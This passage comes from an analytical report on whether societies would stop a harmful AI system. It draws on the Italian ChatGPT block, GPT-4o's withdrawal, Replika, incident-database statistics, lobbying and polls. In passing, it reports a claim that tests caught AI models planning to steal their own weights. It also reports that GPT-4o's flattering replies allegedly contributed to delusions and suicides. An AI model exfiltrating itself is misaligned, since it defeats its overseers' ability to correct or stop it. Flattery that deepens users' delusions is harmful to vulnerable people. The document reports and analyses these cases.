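Losing a tool could help beginners if the tool often misled them. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. The gain for beginners peaked two days after the block began and then shrank. The study replaces their earlier paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which reported that output fell by around 50% for two business days. That figure applied only to releases (finished versions of software) by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Only about 2.4% of these users published a release on a typical day, and the group's total activity did not change significantly.

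Besides length, the two later studies differ in how they define experience and measure activity. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted anyone who had joined GitHub since 2017, about half the sample, as less experienced, and recorded whether people did anything in a day rather than how much. Both studies cover only public projects, so they miss most of what programmers do inside companies. The longer study is probably the better guide to a block lasting weeks, and it points to a modest average loss that fell mainly on beginners. But two careful studies found opposite effects on beginners, so the 15.2% figure doesn't warrant much confidence.

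#### Share prices

Investors seem to have expected larger losses. Bertomeu and colleagues ranked companies by how many of their workers' tasks ChatGPT could do or assist with. During Italy's block of ChatGPT, shares in the more exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed ones, after accounting for how similar companies elsewhere in Europe performed. Smaller and newer companies suffered most. The gap did not noticeably close in the two months after ChatGPT came back.

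The 9% figure compares exposed firms with others, so it does not mean that Italian companies as a whole lost 9% of their value. The paper found no significant change in the overall Italian stock market. One explanation it offers is that large established firms gained a little because the block held back smaller rivals that ChatGPT would have helped.

Four weeks without a chatbot also probably did not do so much damage directly. As late as the third quarter of 2024, only about 11% of Italian firms with at least 50 employees reported using AI, according to SUERF's *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*. Investors were more likely worried that Italy would keep restricting AI, which would also explain why prices did not recover when the service returned. If so, a short shutdown can be expensive because investors expect more restrictions to follow.

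*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the version published in an economics journal, focuses on a narrower effect. Financial analysts in Italy published fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and their forecasts became less accurate. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares also widened, a sign that the market was working less well.

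#### Getting around the block

Many Italians looked for ways around the block. The usual one is a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches about VPNs in Italy jumped by 52 points on a scale of 0 to 100 on the first working day of the block. Over that week, searches averaged about 21 points above the expected level. Use of Tor bridges, a harder-to-detect way of hiding where a connection comes from, rose by about a tenth.

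Evasion makes the cost of a block harder to measure, because some people counted as cut off were still using ChatGPT. To check for this, Bonabi and colleagues analyzed the first week alone, when fewer people would have set up a VPN, and got similar results. Many employers forbid VPNs on work computers, so a block may do more to stop office workers than people at home.

Longer bans do not necessarily work better. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) reported more use of ChatGPT in scientific research in countries that prohibited it, such as China, than in countries that allowed it. Countries with bans may have more scientists with a reason to use a chatbot, such as the need to write in English, and the bans themselves probably did not increase use. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a national block keeps determined users out.

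#### How dependence has grown since

The Italian figures are now a poor guide to the harm a similar block would do. ChatGPT was four months old when OpenAI withdrew it from Italy. It had about 100 million weekly users worldwide in November 2023 and more than 900 million in OpenAI's more recent count. Many companies have also built models into their own products, so people may rely on ChatGPT without visiting its website.

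Accidental outages give some idea of how a shutdown would affect users. On 10 June 2025 ChatGPT partly failed for more than ten hours, and users around the world complained that they could not work. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, made both ChatGPT and its rival Claude unavailable to many people for several hours, so they could not switch from one to the other. Reports of outages usually give their length and the number of complaints but not how much work people lost, so they are better evidence of wide use than of cost.

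When Fable 5 was withdrawn in 2026, companies had to search their own software to find out where they were using it, a sign that they depended on the model in ways their managers had not measured. If every other Anthropic model, including Opus 4.8, had also been shut down, companies would have found it much harder to cope.

### GPT-4o and Replika

GPT-4o was a ChatGPT model that many users found unusually warm. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5, without warning ordinary users. The company was replacing an old product with one it considered better, and no government was involved.

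Users objected at once, many under the slogan #keep4o. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and within a week they had it. He called the sudden removal a mistake and promised plenty of notice next time. Free users, who had no subscriptions to cancel, did not get the model back.

In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026), Huiqian Lai studied 1,482 social media posts from the campaign and found two main reasons for it. Some people had built their work around the model, and others had come to see it as a companion. These private complaints became a collective protest largely because OpenAI had taken away users' choice of model. The posts come from people who felt strongly enough to write them, so they are better evidence about the campaign than about ChatGPT users in general.

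In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter people too much. Families and users later sued the company, alleging that the model's agreeable replies had contributed to delusions and suicides. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some emotionally sensitive messages to other models, and users complained about that too. The protesters wanted to keep the warmth that worried critics, so an official who had ordered the model's withdrawal to protect users would have faced opposition from some of those users.

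OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed it for individual subscribers on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which could be several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. That figure understates demand because free users could not choose the model. Users again started petitions and wrote angry posts, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

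The companion app Replika had gone through something similar three years earlier. Its maker, Luka, sold subscribers a virtual friend or partner that could take part in erotic role-play. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. At about the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. This restricted the companions without shutting them down, but many users felt that somebody they knew had changed overnight. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, Luka restored the earlier version for people who had joined before February.

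*Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that, after the update, users who thought their companion had lost its identity were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less. In related surveys, users said they felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than that of various other products. These people had chosen a companion app, so the results would not apply to all chatbot users. But they do suggest why a better replacement may not console an attached user. GPT-5 could do most of the same tasks as GPT-4o, but the campaigners missed GPT-4o for other reasons.

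Both cases are relevant to systems that make money for their owners at users' expense, because an owner who encourages attachment to keep people talking also gains customers who will defend the product later.

### Nepal's social media ban, September 2025

On 4 September 2025, Nepal's government ordered internet companies to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp, Instagram, YouTube and X, saying the platforms had missed a deadline to register with the authorities. TikTok and Viber had registered and stayed online. The ban cut many families off from relatives working abroad, whose wages support a large part of the economy, and hurt small businesses that sold through the blocked platforms.

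On 8 September thousands of young people protested in Kathmandu and other cities. Police opened fire, and 19 people died that day. The government lifted the ban that night, about four days after imposing it. The next day crowds set fire to the parliament and other public buildings, and the prime minister, K.P. Sharma Oli, resigned. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

The social media ban is best seen as a trigger for the unrest that brought down Nepal's government, not as its only cause. Young Nepalis were already angry about corruption and a lack of jobs. In the weeks before the ban, they had been sharing posts that contrasted the luxurious lives of politicians' children with their own. The ban gave people with different complaints a shared grievance on the same day, and to many it looked like an attempt to silence the posts about corruption. The worst destruction came after the government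 had restored the platforms, when crowds were protesting the previous day's killings.

Social media bans are only a partial guide to how people would react to an AI shutdown. People use social media to talk to each other and organise protests, so a ban can look like censorship, while shutting down a shopping assistant would not. A general chatbot falls somewhere in between because people ask it about politics. A government that blocked a popular one shortly before an election would have trouble convincing users that its motive wasn't political.

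### What made reactions stronger or weaker

| What people lost | Notice | Nearest substitute | Who decided | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 2026 | None for users | Opus 4.8 | US Commerce Department | Refund requests, an open letter |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | None for users | Access through a VPN | Privacy regulator | Complaints and evasion |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Campaign that won a partial reversal |
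| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Two weeks | Newer models | OpenAI | Petitions, no reversal |
| Replika's erotic feature, 2023 | None | The altered companion | Luka | Grief and a partial reversal |
| 26 platforms in Nepal, 2025 | A week for companies to register | VPNs, registered platforms | Government | Mass protests |

These six cases can't isolate the effect of any one factor, because any two of them differ in several ways. GPT-4o comes closest to a fair comparison, because the same company withdrew the same model twice. The first time, it gave no warning and had to reverse the decision within days, while the second time it gave two weeks' notice and kept to its decision. But by the second withdrawal, in February 2026, users had also had six months to move to something else, and free users had lost the model long before. Notice probably helped, if only because nobody could claim to have been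 caught off guard, but it doesn't fully explain the different outcome.

Giving notice is also not always safe. If an AI is helping people break into hospital computers, two weeks' warning gives them two more weeks to do it. If a product does harm slowly, a regulator could usually give customers time to save their records and find another supplier before the shutdown.

Substitutes seem to matter most for people who use a system as a tool. Fable 5's customers could switch to Opus 4.8, and they complained mainly about money and inconvenience. In Italy, people could still reach ChatGPT through a VPN, which may have kept them from putting more pressure on the regulator. A block that is easy to evade causes less resentment but also achieves less. A hospital with no second scheduling system would have nothing to switch to, and a VPN would be of little use.

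A small group of users can complain loudly when they are attached to a system. The people who wanted GPT-4o back were a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, yet they got the company to change its decision in August 2025. The Italian developers who lost some output were far less visible, although their losses were easier to measure. An official who judged the harm of a shutdown by the volume of complaints would therefore overestimate the harm to some groups and miss other groups altogether. The reaction of Replika's users also shows that a mild restriction can hurt people badly if it changes the part of a system they care about.

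How people interpret a shutdown order depends partly on whether they trust whoever gives it. Nepal's government said it was enforcing a registration rule, but many young people saw it as censorship because they already thought their leaders were corrupt. The US government didn't publish its order to Anthropic, so security experts who doubted the danger had little official reasoning to weigh against the company's account. Italy's regulator did better by naming the privacy law it thought OpenAI had broken, listing what the company had to change and setting a deadline. The block ended within a month. Even so, a deputy prime minister objected and thousands of Italians looked for a VPN.

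## Whether a society would choose to act

A harmful AI may stay on even if officials have the legal power to stop it and its users have good substitutes. For it to be stopped, the people it harms have to complain and somebody has to take up their complaint, and the owner will be working against both.

### Small losses and one large gain

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group often defeats a much larger one that has more at stake in total. Suppose an AI pricing system costs 50 million people $20 a year each and earns its owner an extra $600 million a year. The customers lose $1 billion a year altogether, so society is $400 million a year worse off. But only the owner has much reason to organise, because each customer loses so little.

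To see why, suppose that every dollar spent for or against a ban changes its chance of passing by one in 50 million. Let c be the amount somebody spends, d the change in the chance that this buys, and g what that person or firm stands to gain each year from getting its way. Spending the money pays off within a year if

d × g > c

A customer who gives $20 to the campaign raises the chance of a ban by one in 2.5 million. A ban would save her $20 a year, so her expected gain, d × g, is $0.000008 a year, less than a thousandth of a cent. The owner is protecting $600 million, so each dollar it spends against the ban is worth $12 to it. Customers as a group gain an average of $400 a year from her $20 gift, but almost all of that goes to other people, who benefit whether or not they gave.

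Olson's argument is weaker when each victim loses more. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination through rent software cost tenants about $300 a year per flat, fifteen times the loss in this example, and tenants did sue. Their lawyers' fees came out of the settlements, so a tenant could benefit without paying for the case in advance. A large corporate customer that loses millions might also pay for a campaign alone. Some people also give time or money because they are angry, whatever they expect to get back. Olson's argument explains why the customers start at a disadvantage, but it doesn't prove that they will lose.

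AI companies and investors spent heavily on the US midterm elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports light regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, many of them in safe seats, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

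On the other side, Public First, a fund that wants stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates won. Scripps News, which calls the group Public First Action, reports that half of the $80 million the group had raised came from Anthropic, an AI company. The owners of AI systems are therefore less united than the single firm in Olson's argument. Still, both funds promote AI and get most of their money from the technology industry. Stricter rules might help the overcharged customers, but neither fund was set up to represent those customers.

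Political spending did not reliably get donors the results they wanted. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. Bores lost, although Public First had spent $15 million to support him. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and endorsed state AI rules that the fund's donors oppose. The Straits Times' *US midterms* suggests that heavy spending by rich donors may have energised their opponents in some races.

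But an owner who wants to keep a system running only has to block new laws. As NDTV Profit points out, a federal bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, so blocking one is much easier than passing one. A spokesman for Leading the Future said that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 of the 100 senators could stop it.

### Waiting until the harm is clear

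A society can change a new technology cheaply, but it does not yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built jobs and businesses around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

The US government withdrew Fable 5 when the model was three days old and almost nobody depended on it. But the order was hard to defend because nobody had shown that the model had caused harm. COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, posed the opposite problem. Perez describes how it influenced American bail and sentencing decisions for years while critics documented its inaccuracy and racial bias and challenged it in court. By then it was part of the legal process, and no institution existed to review, suspend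 or withdraw it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges keep using it in sentencing, with some cautions.

The invented pricing system shows how this affects a politician. Suppose that stopping it in its first year would cost users $50 million in disruption, but nobody has measured the overcharge yet. By the sixth year, researchers have established that customers lose $1 billion a year, but shops have let go of the people who used to set prices, so a shutdown would cause $1.5 billion of disruption. Customers' savings would match that cost after eighteen months. A politician who faces an election in twelve months would get the blame for the disruption before the vote, while much of the savings would come after it.

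Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that stay easy to correct, so that mistakes do less harm once people discover them. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For an AI system, staying easy to correct might mean keeping a second supplier or staff who can do the work by hand. Both cost money, and the system's owner would rather its customers had neither.

### Rival firms and rival countries

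A company that gives up a profitable but harmful practice may lose the business to a competitor. If the owner of the pricing system stops overcharging, shops may buy a rival's program that overcharges just as much, and customers will be no better off. So even a manager who dislikes the practice has a reason to wait for a rule that applies to every company.

Governments make the same argument about other countries. President Trump has resisted slowing down AI because he worries that China will gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In April he said there should be safeguards or a kill switch, but he has since called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In September he and the leaders of major AI companies signed a voluntary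 accord that calls for internal and external reviews but sets no legal penalty for companies that break it.

An executive order from early June 2026 took a similar approach. Perez explains that it recognises the risks of the most advanced models and of AI agents, but does not say who may order a company to halt one. It also does not authorise requiring companies to get permission before release. About a week later, despite opposing new rules, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models because it saw a security threat. Its Justice Department also used existing competition law to restrict a commercial product in a settlement with RealPage.

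The British government has rejected a kill switch more explicitly. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would have let ministers order an emergency shutdown. On 11 September the Cabinet Office replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). The government said companies were responsible for developing their products safely, and pointed to the research of its AI Security Institute. It was still considering proportionate, targeted measures against the most serious risks. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports a blunter version of the argument, that a British switch would not protect Britain from superintelligent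 systems built in the United States.

These objections are reasonable if the danger is an AI that could attack Britain from abroad. They are much weaker if the danger is a product that overcharges British customers, because blocking it in Britain would protect them whatever happened elsewhere. Indonesia and Malaysia, for example, could block Grok within their own borders even though they could not stop it from running in other countries.

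The argument about China is relevant to commercial products because developers use the income from them to pay for research. A rule that cut this income heavily could slow research. But a developer that rents its model to thousands of businesses would lose very little if shopping assistants stopped pressuring customers who were short of money.

### Fossil fuels, leaded petrol and CFCs

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares a harmful AI to the fossil-fuel industry. He describes a company as already a kind of machine that pursues profit, a goal that leaves out much of what people care about. Societies have known for decades that burning coal, oil and gas heats the planet, but they have not shut the industry down. He therefore doubts that people would easily switch off an AI that served its owner in the same way.

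The comparison is persuasive up to a point. Oil companies have the concentrated interest that Olson described, and some of them publicly questioned climate science that their own researchers had confirmed. But ending fossil fuel use immediately would have stopped farms, hospitals and most transport. The companies have therefore survived partly because society depends on their products, and a sensible government that ignored every lobbyist would still have kept them running for some time.

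Societies have also stopped the sale of profitable products that did serious harm. Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 because lead kept engines from knocking. After workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning, the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales in 1925. A government committee studied it for a few months and found no good grounds for a ban, so sales resumed in 1926. For about the next forty years, the industry paid for most of the research into its product's safety.

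Carmakers eventually came to want unleaded petrol because the Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner exhaust, and lead ruins the catalytic converters they used to achieve it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made larger filling stations offer unleaded petrol from 1974 and began reducing the lead in other petrol. Ethyl challenged the reductions in court and lost in 1976. National surveys then found that lead in Americans' blood was falling along with lead in petrol. In 1985 the EPA ordered a further cut of about 90% and let refiners trade lead allowances to give those facing the highest costs more time. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, 73 years after the first sale. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

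Governments acted much faster on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most spray cans that used them in 1978, but DuPont, the largest producer, opposed wider limits until 1986. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. The treaty first required partial cuts and later a complete phase-out, which rich countries largely finished in 1996. It restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and a fund set up in 1990 helped poorer countries pay for the change.

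DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of its revenue. The company expected to sell the chemicals that replaced them. Carmakers also had a financial interest in removing lead. In both cases, a large industry either wanted the change or could accept it, which greatly reduced the disadvantage that Olson described. Substitutes also let people keep their cars and refrigerators, and because the rules applied to all producers, none would lose customers to a rival by complying. Fossil fuels, by contrast, had no cheap substitute in many uses for most of their history, and an oil company that stopped selling oil would have lost most of its business.

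These cases better support the claim, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that it is hard to get companies to give up revenue. Ethyl restarted sales as soon as it could, and DuPont gave up CFCs only after governments had signed a treaty against them. According to the website, when tests caught AI models planning to steal their own weights, developers found reasons to dismiss each case, such as that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test too artificial. The website doesn't count such cases, so it can't show how often developers respond this way. Even if companies rarely act on their own, the two phase-outs show that governments can make them act.

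The shopping assistant would be fairly easy to deal with by these standards. A version that doesn't pressure poor customers could replace it, and one rule could apply to every retailer. However, no rich industry stands to gain from such a rule, and the harm is harder to measure than lead in blood. A general model that earns most of its developer's income is a harder case, because its developer's position is much more like an oil company's than DuPont's.

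### How often people stop a harmful AI

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a nonprofit, to find out how often anyone stops an AI that does harm. It held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently, using the same fixed instructions. The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether somebody could have stopped it. Removing 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part left 1,213.

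| Outcome | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A company or other private body withdrew the system | 76 | 6% |
| An agency or government ordered a stop | 58 | 5% |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 | 3% |
| A platform or cloud company cut the system off | 34 | 3% |
| A technical cutoff inside the system worked | 32 | 3% |
| Somebody could have stopped the system but did not | 340 | 28% |
| Legal or institutional authority for a stop was missing | 506 | 42% |
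| Technology for a stop was missing | 126 | 10% |

Nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents (80%). In 340 of these, somebody could have stopped it, and these cases bear most directly on whether a society would act. Together with the 241 incidents in which someone did stop the system, they make 581 in which someone had a usable way to stop it. People used it in only about four in ten of those incidents.

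Lack of authority was more common than refusal to use it. In 139 incidents of economic harm, people could have stopped the system but didn't, and in 128 of these, legal or institutional authority was missing. People stopped AI agents 32% of the time, compared with 23% for less autonomous systems that assist a human decision and 18% for other tools. A program that recommends prices to a person would count as assisting a human decision. Perez warns that the classification by autonomy is the least reliable part of the data.

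The 80% figure may make people seem more passive than they were, because Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In one incident, a security robot hit a small child in a shopping mall and kept patrolling. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but this did not count as a stop because the harm was already complete. The database also depends on public reports, so it probably misses many cases in which someone quietly turned a system off before it hurt anyone. It probably misses many small overcharges too, because they rarely make the news.

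Using language models to classify the incidents adds more uncertainty. The two models gave the same answer for 80% of incidents when judging what had stopped the system, but for only 60% when judging whether a stop was feasible. After correction for chance agreement, the scores were 0.46 and 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Perez resolved the disagreements using rules he had fixed beforehand. He also re-examined 24 cases in which the models had agreed and changed five of the classifications, which shows that both models can make the same mistake. He Deliberately chose difficult cases, so this share is not the overall error rate.

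The finding that authority was usually missing also depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes and other AI-made content on online platforms. He treated these as a gap in the law, although he also noted in his instructions that no technology can reliably screen such content in advance. Giving this limitation more weight would move many of the 506 cases to the technical group. The main results still hold when he uses only the incidents on which both models agreed. The study is therefore good evidence that people seldom interrupt reported AI harms, but rougher evidence of why.

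### What people tell pollsters and how they vote

Many Americans say they want AI development to pause. The London firm Public First (not the American political fund) surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. In that poll, 48% favoured pausing development of "more advanced AI models" and 31% favoured continuing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Klaassen and Frazier's figure of one half comes from this poll. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that another 22% did not know, and that 58% of people on the left and 44% of people on the right, grouped by their 2024 votes, supported a pause.

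Fewer people want to go further than a pause. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few thought AI should be stopped completely, and more wanted it to slow down. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which is hard to combine with a slowdown unless China slows down as well.

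A third poll, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast", while 27% thought the speed was "about right" and 8% "too slow", the Los Angeles Times reports. The interviews took place from 24 to 28 September, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026).

None of these questions was about turning off a product that people already use. A pause on more advanced models would let people keep today's chatbots, so support for shutting those chatbots down is probably lower than 48%. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH. Someone who holds both opinions may want the government to act against AI in general but still object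 if it withdraws a product they find useful.

People's votes also depend on many things besides AI. AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters in the November midterms, but not the most important one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). When voters in CBS News' exit polls had to choose a single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). The AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters had a similar result, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Each voter casts one vote on all of these issues, and losing $20 a year to a pricing program is unlikely to decide that vote.

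Voters who care a lot about AI may also not know which party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, according to Pointer. If neither party expects to win votes by acting, both can ignore the issue.

Some candidates won after campaigning against AI companies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in Texas and Ohio who used voters' unease about data centres to defeat Republicans. But Democrats did well generally. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times notes that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. We therefore can't tell from the results how many votes changed because of concerns about AI.

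The election results may still change how politicians behave. Alex Jacquez, policy chief at the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collective, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters more than pro-AI spending. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, said that the new Democratic majority in the House must make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority. A House majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas by itself, but it needs the Senate and usually the president to pass a law.

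### What AI companies paused in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. It also postponed the public share sale it had planned for that year, Pointer reports. Earlier in the summer it had delayed GPT-5.6, under protest, at the government's request, according to Perez.

OpenAI may have given up a lot of expected income by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, which counts against the idea that an AI company will always put money first. But neither model was on sale yet, so no customer lost a product and OpenAI's existing income continued. Anthropic did withdraw two models that customers were already using, but under a government order it opposed.

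More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July calling for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside the companies and coordinated checks on what new models can do. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposal the same day. Perez notes that these proposals concern how quickly companies develop more capable systems and do not address how to stop one that is already running.

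Companies have withdrawn systems already in public use without waiting for an order. Perez's examples include Microsoft, which took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it produced racist and antisemitic messages, and Uber, which suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after a car killed a pedestrian. But Tay was an experiment and Uber was still testing its cars, so neither company gave up an important source of income. When OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, it restored an earlier version and could keep charging its subscribers.

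All of these companies also had their own reasons to act. An agent that breaks into other people's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits, and a racist chatbot embarrasses the company that made it. The retailer with the shopping assistant has less to fear, since customers may never learn why they spent so much. Its managers would have to give up income they already receive to help customers who have not complained.

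## How anger over AI harm turns hostile

Some customers will find out what the shopping assistant did to them and still get no remedy. They can complain to the retailer, which earns money from the sales pitch, or to a regulator, which may have more urgent cases. Most people in this position give up, some join a campaign, and a very few threaten or attack someone. In 2026 Americans lawfully delayed data centres and voted out local officials who had approved them. Prosecutors also charged a man with trying to murder the head of OpenAI. Both count as public backlash, but almost nobody who campaigns against AI goes on to attack anyone.

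### Steps from a grievance to an attack

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, has proposed a theory of how AI could lead to political violence. According to Tech Policy Press, he groups grievances about AI into three areas: the economy, the power of the state and other institutions, and people's social and personal lives. For example, a worker who loses a job to software has an economic grievance, while a parent whose child came to harm after long conversations with a chatbot has a personal one.

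His theory implies a path of roughly five steps:

1. Someone suffers a harm or expects to suffer one.
2. They look for someone to blame.
3. They conclude that complaints, courts and elections will not help.
4. They settle on a person or place within reach.
5. A few of them turn to intimidation or violence.

When AI causes harm, it can be hard to find someone to blame. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, the developer, the deployer and the bank each did part of the work, and perhaps nobody made a decision about that applicant. Veilleux-Lepage calls this the accountability gap. He expects people who can't find the person responsible to blame somebody they can see, such as a famous chief executive or a councillor who approved a data centre. The gap is narrower in some cases. RealPage's software recommended rents, but tenants knew which landlord had raised theirs.

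The speed of AI adoption makes the problem worse. Veilleux-Lepage said at a July 2026 event that Americans' adoption of the car, the telephone and the internet paled beside their adoption of AI in the past two or three years (The National, 2026). Courts, regulators and unions often need years to adapt to a new technology. If AI spreads faster than they can adapt, more people will have complaints that no institution is ready to handle.

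Veilleux-Lepage built the theory from historical comparisons and a few recent cases, and he has not tested it on representative data. He doesn't claim that a grievance is enough to make someone violent. Other research supports some steps in the theory better than others.

Psychologists have studied the first step most. *Relative Deprivation* (Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues, 2012) combined 210 studies of people who felt worse off than they should be. This feeling was often only weakly linked to protest and other behaviour, but the link was stronger in studies that also measured whether people resented the unfairness. A customer who overpays by $20 and doesn't resent it is therefore unlikely to do anything about it.

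The best support for the third step comes from *Explaining Radical Group Behavior* (Tausch, Becker and colleagues, 2011), which reports surveys on student protests in Germany and on the grievances of Muslims in India and Britain. Respondents who thought their group could change things were more willing to take ordinary political action and less willing to support extreme action. Anger was linked mainly to ordinary protest, while contempt for the other side was linked to extreme action. The surveys measured attitudes and intentions, so they can't prove that hopelessness makes people violent.

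There is less evidence about how people choose targets, and much of it comes from looking back at known attackers. The harm attackers blame on a target need not be real. In 2020, people destroyed about 90 phone masts in Britain after false claims spread online that 5G masts were linked to COVID-19.

People also don't necessarily take the steps in order. *Terrorism as a Process* (Lygre, Eid and colleagues, 2011) reviewed a well-known model that compares the route into terrorism to a staircase. The review found evidence for many of the processes on individual steps, but not for the claim that people move from one step to the next. A step-by-step account of how AI harm leads to violence has the same weakness, because someone may want to be violent first and find a cause later.

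A grievance against AI is also a poor predictor of violence. In the October poll, 57% of Americans, or about 150 million adults, said AI was bad for society. If ten of them had attacked somebody over AI in 2026, that would be one in 15 million. Police who treated hostility to AI as a warning sign would have to watch more than half the country.

### Data centres

Data centres are the part of the AI industry that people are most likely to see. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. Data Center Watch is a tracker maintained by the AI research firm 10a Labs, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026).

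| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Active opposition groups |
|---|---|---|
| Two years covered by the tracker's first report | $64 billion | 142 in 24 states |
| All of 2025 | $156 billion | 396 at the end of the year |
| January to March 2026 | $130 billion | 833 in 49 states |

In the first three months of 2026, opponents held up projects worth almost as much as those they held up in all of 2025. The 2025 total comes from The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026), and the group counts for the end of 2025 and for March 2026 come from Fortune (2026).

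These figures may make the opposition look more successful than it was, because they combine delays with cancellations. Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* (2026) describes all 75 projects as successfully blocked. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, counted the two separately and found that opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed $46 billion. If the same split held in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion of projects and delayed about $93 billion.

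The free summary of the 2026 figures also doesn't explain the tracker's criteria for attributing a delay to opposition. A developer might be waiting for a grid connection or a loan at the same time. The dollar values depend heavily on a few very large projects. More than half of the 2025 total came from projects that opponents held up between March and June.

The first report found that opponents mostly had local concerns, such as electricity bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space. None of these has much to do with software that overcharges tenants or pressures poor customers. The growth of the opposition is good evidence that people will organise against the AI industry, but not that they are angry about what its products do.

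### Festus, Missouri

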